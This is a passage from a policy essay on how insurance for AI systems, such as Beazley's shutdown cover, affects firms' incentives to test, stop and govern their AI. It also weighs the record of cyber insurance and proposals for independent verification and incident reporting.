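Waiting periods discourage short shutdowns, which may be the most useful kind. If the engineers could check the chargers in two hours, the retailer would lose about £6,700 and the insurer would pay none of it. If the policy covers the loss from the first hour once a shutdown outlasts the waiting period, the retailer can save money by staying closed longer. Suppose a larger retailer loses £20,000 an hour and has a 12-hour waiting period and a £50,000 retention. An 11-hour shutdown costs it £220,000, but a 13-hour one costs it only £50,000. If the policy deducts the first 12 hours instead, the retailer has no such reason to stay closed.

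An insurer could prevent some needless shutdowns by requiring its consent, as Beazley's older shutdown clause does. But the insurer has a financial reason to refuse even when stopping is the right decision for the public. In the original case, it pays £390,000 if the retailer stops and nothing under this policy if the retailer carries on and damages customers' property.

Other insurance can undo the benefit too. If the retailer also had a liability policy that required it to pay only the first £100,000 of customers' claims, its expected cost from keeping the assistant on would fall to £20,000. It would then leave the assistant on even with shutdown cover.

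An insurer can also raise a client's premium after a claim. If a shutdown claim added £30,000 a year to the premium for three years, it would double the retailer's £90,000 cost and discourage some needless shutdowns. And an insurer could refuse to pay for faults the firm knew about at launch. That would penalise a firm that ignored its test results, but might also encourage firms to test less or keep worse records.

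### Fines and early legal advice

Moral hazard is a more serious problem where the law allows firms to insure fines, because the cover doesn't pay them to do anything cautious. Suppose a €20,000 legal review would cut a recruitment agency's chance of a €2 million fine from 4% to 2%. The review would save an uninsured agency €40,000 on average. If a policy pays everything above a €50,000 retention, the review would save only €1,000 on average, so the agency will probably skip it.

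A low sub-limit helps here, though it can defeat the purpose of shutdown cover. If the insurer paid no more than €500,000 of the fine, the agency would still have to pay the other €1.5 million. The review would then be worth €30,000 to the agency, more than the review costs.

Cover for defence costs is easier to justify. An agency that has to pay its own lawyer may put off calling one, send the regulator a careless answer and keep using the model in the meantime. A lawyer involved from the first week can advise the agency to suspend the model, keep its records and cooperate, which may also reduce any fine.

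But lawyers can also make it harder for a firm to learn from its mistakes. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe cyber insurers bringing in lawyers early to keep information about an incident out of later lawsuits. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful about insurance overall but agrees on this point. Lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked firm. If a lawyer did the same after an investigation of the agency's AI model, the agency might never learn why the model gave older applicants lower scores, and so couldn't fix the problem.

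Trout cites a 2015 study of employment insurance by Shauhin Talesh, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits and did less to promote a healthy workplace. An insurer that covers AI investigations could likewise give firms a compliance checklist that makes a biased model easier to defend without making it fairer.

### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped that insurers would improve security by giving discounts to careful firms, much as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. Insurers would see from their claims which protections worked, and could update their requirements every year.

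The cyber insurance market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that it did little to strengthen security. Most insurers set prices by a firm's revenue and industry, so a firm that spent more on security often paid the same premium as before. Insurers also relied on long questionnaires that could miss important details. For example, a firm might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

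Competition discouraged insurers from inspecting clients more closely. Closer inspection costs money and annoys clients, who can go to an insurer that asks less. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, many insurers kept to questionnaires for this reason. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which protections worked, partly because lawyers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which ones a hacked firm had.

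Trout replied to them in January 2026. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously, and now agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Trout also argues that crude pricing can help. If an AI company's premium rises with the scale of its business, the company pays more as it takes more risk, even if the insurer can't tell how careful it is.

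Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, though the underlying research predates the job. The argument about crude prices is sound, but it concerns how much AI a firm uses, and such prices give the retailer no reason to test its assistant. The new scans and requirements are better evidence that insurers can learn, but it took them about two decades, and competition could reverse some of the progress. *The AI governance gap*, by the cyber insurer Resilience, says that after several years of low prices some insurers ask fewer questions to win business.

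### What Beazley asks its clients

Beazley doesn't appear to have published the questions it asks before granting the AI covers. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, but doesn't list the questions or say which policies they apply to. Business Quarter says only that the cover is subject to underwriting requirements and that clients remain responsible for governance and compliance.

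Beazley's security business, Beazley Security, sells consulting services that give some idea of what the insurer considers good practice. It places clients at one of five stages, from "unmanaged" AI use to safeguards at scale. It helps them write rules for staff, keep a register of AI risks, check suppliers and set limits on what agents may do. It also tests whether an attacker could trick an agent into leaking data or misusing its tools. Nothing on the page describing these services makes them a condition of insurance.

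Other insurers' questions are also only partly public. Dan Burke of the broker Woodruff Sawyer said in CFO Brew's *AI risks bring new scrutiny to cyber insurance policies* (2026) that cyber underwriters had become much more interested in how firms use governance frameworks to reduce AI risk. Philadelphia Indemnity asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software and services, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The answer shows roughly how much AI business a firm does but not how carefully, and cyber pricing had the same weakness.

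These reports seem to conflict with what a UK broker told Sellers, that insurers have no consistent set of questions about clients' AI. Both could be true if Beazley has its own questions and many of its competitors don't. Small firms may also face fewer questions than large ones. Luckham (2026), in *Beazley leaning on data-driven underwriting in soft market*, reported that Beazley increasingly relies on data to underwrite cyber cover for small and medium-sized firms, to stay disciplined while competition is strong. Such data probably wouldn't show whether anyone has the authority to switch off a pricing agent overnight.

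The most useful condition for shutdown cover might be a yearly drill. Beazley could require the retailer to turn off its pricing system, run the shop by hand for an afternoon and record how long the change took. The drill would show whether the retailer can stop the system safely, and practice should shorten any real shutdown. Beazley could also ask for a written rule on when to stop the system, which would make needless shutdowns easier to challenge.

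### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that "underwriting standards often act as a form of guardrails". CSIS agrees and cites two older examples. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers set up a research institute in 1959 whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

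In these examples, outsiders could check whether firms met the standard. An inspector can see a sprinkler, and a crash test gives much the same result whoever pays for it. CSIS therefore accepts most of Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance but attributes the problems they describe to the lack of a way to verify compliance. Elsewhere in the same report, however, it says that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with its description of those requirements as shallow.

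Its main remedy is to license independent verification organisations, which would test AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut has passed a law for a voluntary pilot with up to five of them, starting in July 2027, and their findings will carry weight in court. AIUC already requires certification for its insurance, with outside tests every quarter. Licensed verification could solve the retailer's testing problem, because an insurer would be more willing to give a discount for tests that a licensed body had checked.

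AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, giving the verifiers a reason to be lenient. It proposes mandatory insurance instead. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence, that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on a verifier still has its own money at risk. But even if its staff own no shares in a client, a verifier still wants the client to hire it again. Letting the insurer choose the verifier would answer the objection better. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of these verifiers, also funded the CSIS report.

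CSIS also wants the US standards agency NIST to run a database of AI incidents, modelled on the aviation reporting system that NASA has operated since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. Reporting to the AI database would be voluntary for routine incidents and compulsory for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, though they see it as a reason to rely less on insurers.

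A retailer that switched off its shopping assistant in time would probably fall under the voluntary part of the reporting scheme, since nobody was hurt. Insurers would learn from such reports what goes wrong and how long repairs take. The reports would be less useful for estimating how often AI systems fail, because nobody would know how many firms had not reported their failures.

### Do insured firms behave differently?

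No published study appears to have tested whether AI insurance changes what firms do, and Beazley's covers are too new for such a study. Even for older kinds of insurance, Trout found few studies strong enough to separate the effect of insurance from other causes.

Some evidence suggests moral hazard, meaning that insurance makes people less careful. A 2004 study of US car insurance by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which Trout cites, found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths. People who buy more insurance against natural disasters do tend to take more precautions, but apparently because worriers do both. Similarly, a survey finding that firms with AI cover test their systems more would not show that the cover made them careful, since careful firms may be keener to buy it.

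Trout also credits insurers with some of the 50% fall in US workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, but machines and working practices improved over the same period, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of insurance.

Beazley may already hold better evidence on shutdowns, because its older shutdown cover became standard in the US in April 2025. It could compare similar US clients hacked before and after that date to see how quickly they disconnected their systems and how much damage the attackers did. If clients with the cover disconnected sooner and lost less, that would support the safety argument for the AI version. Beazley would also need to compare how often clients were hacked, since the cover might have made them less careful about preventing attacks.
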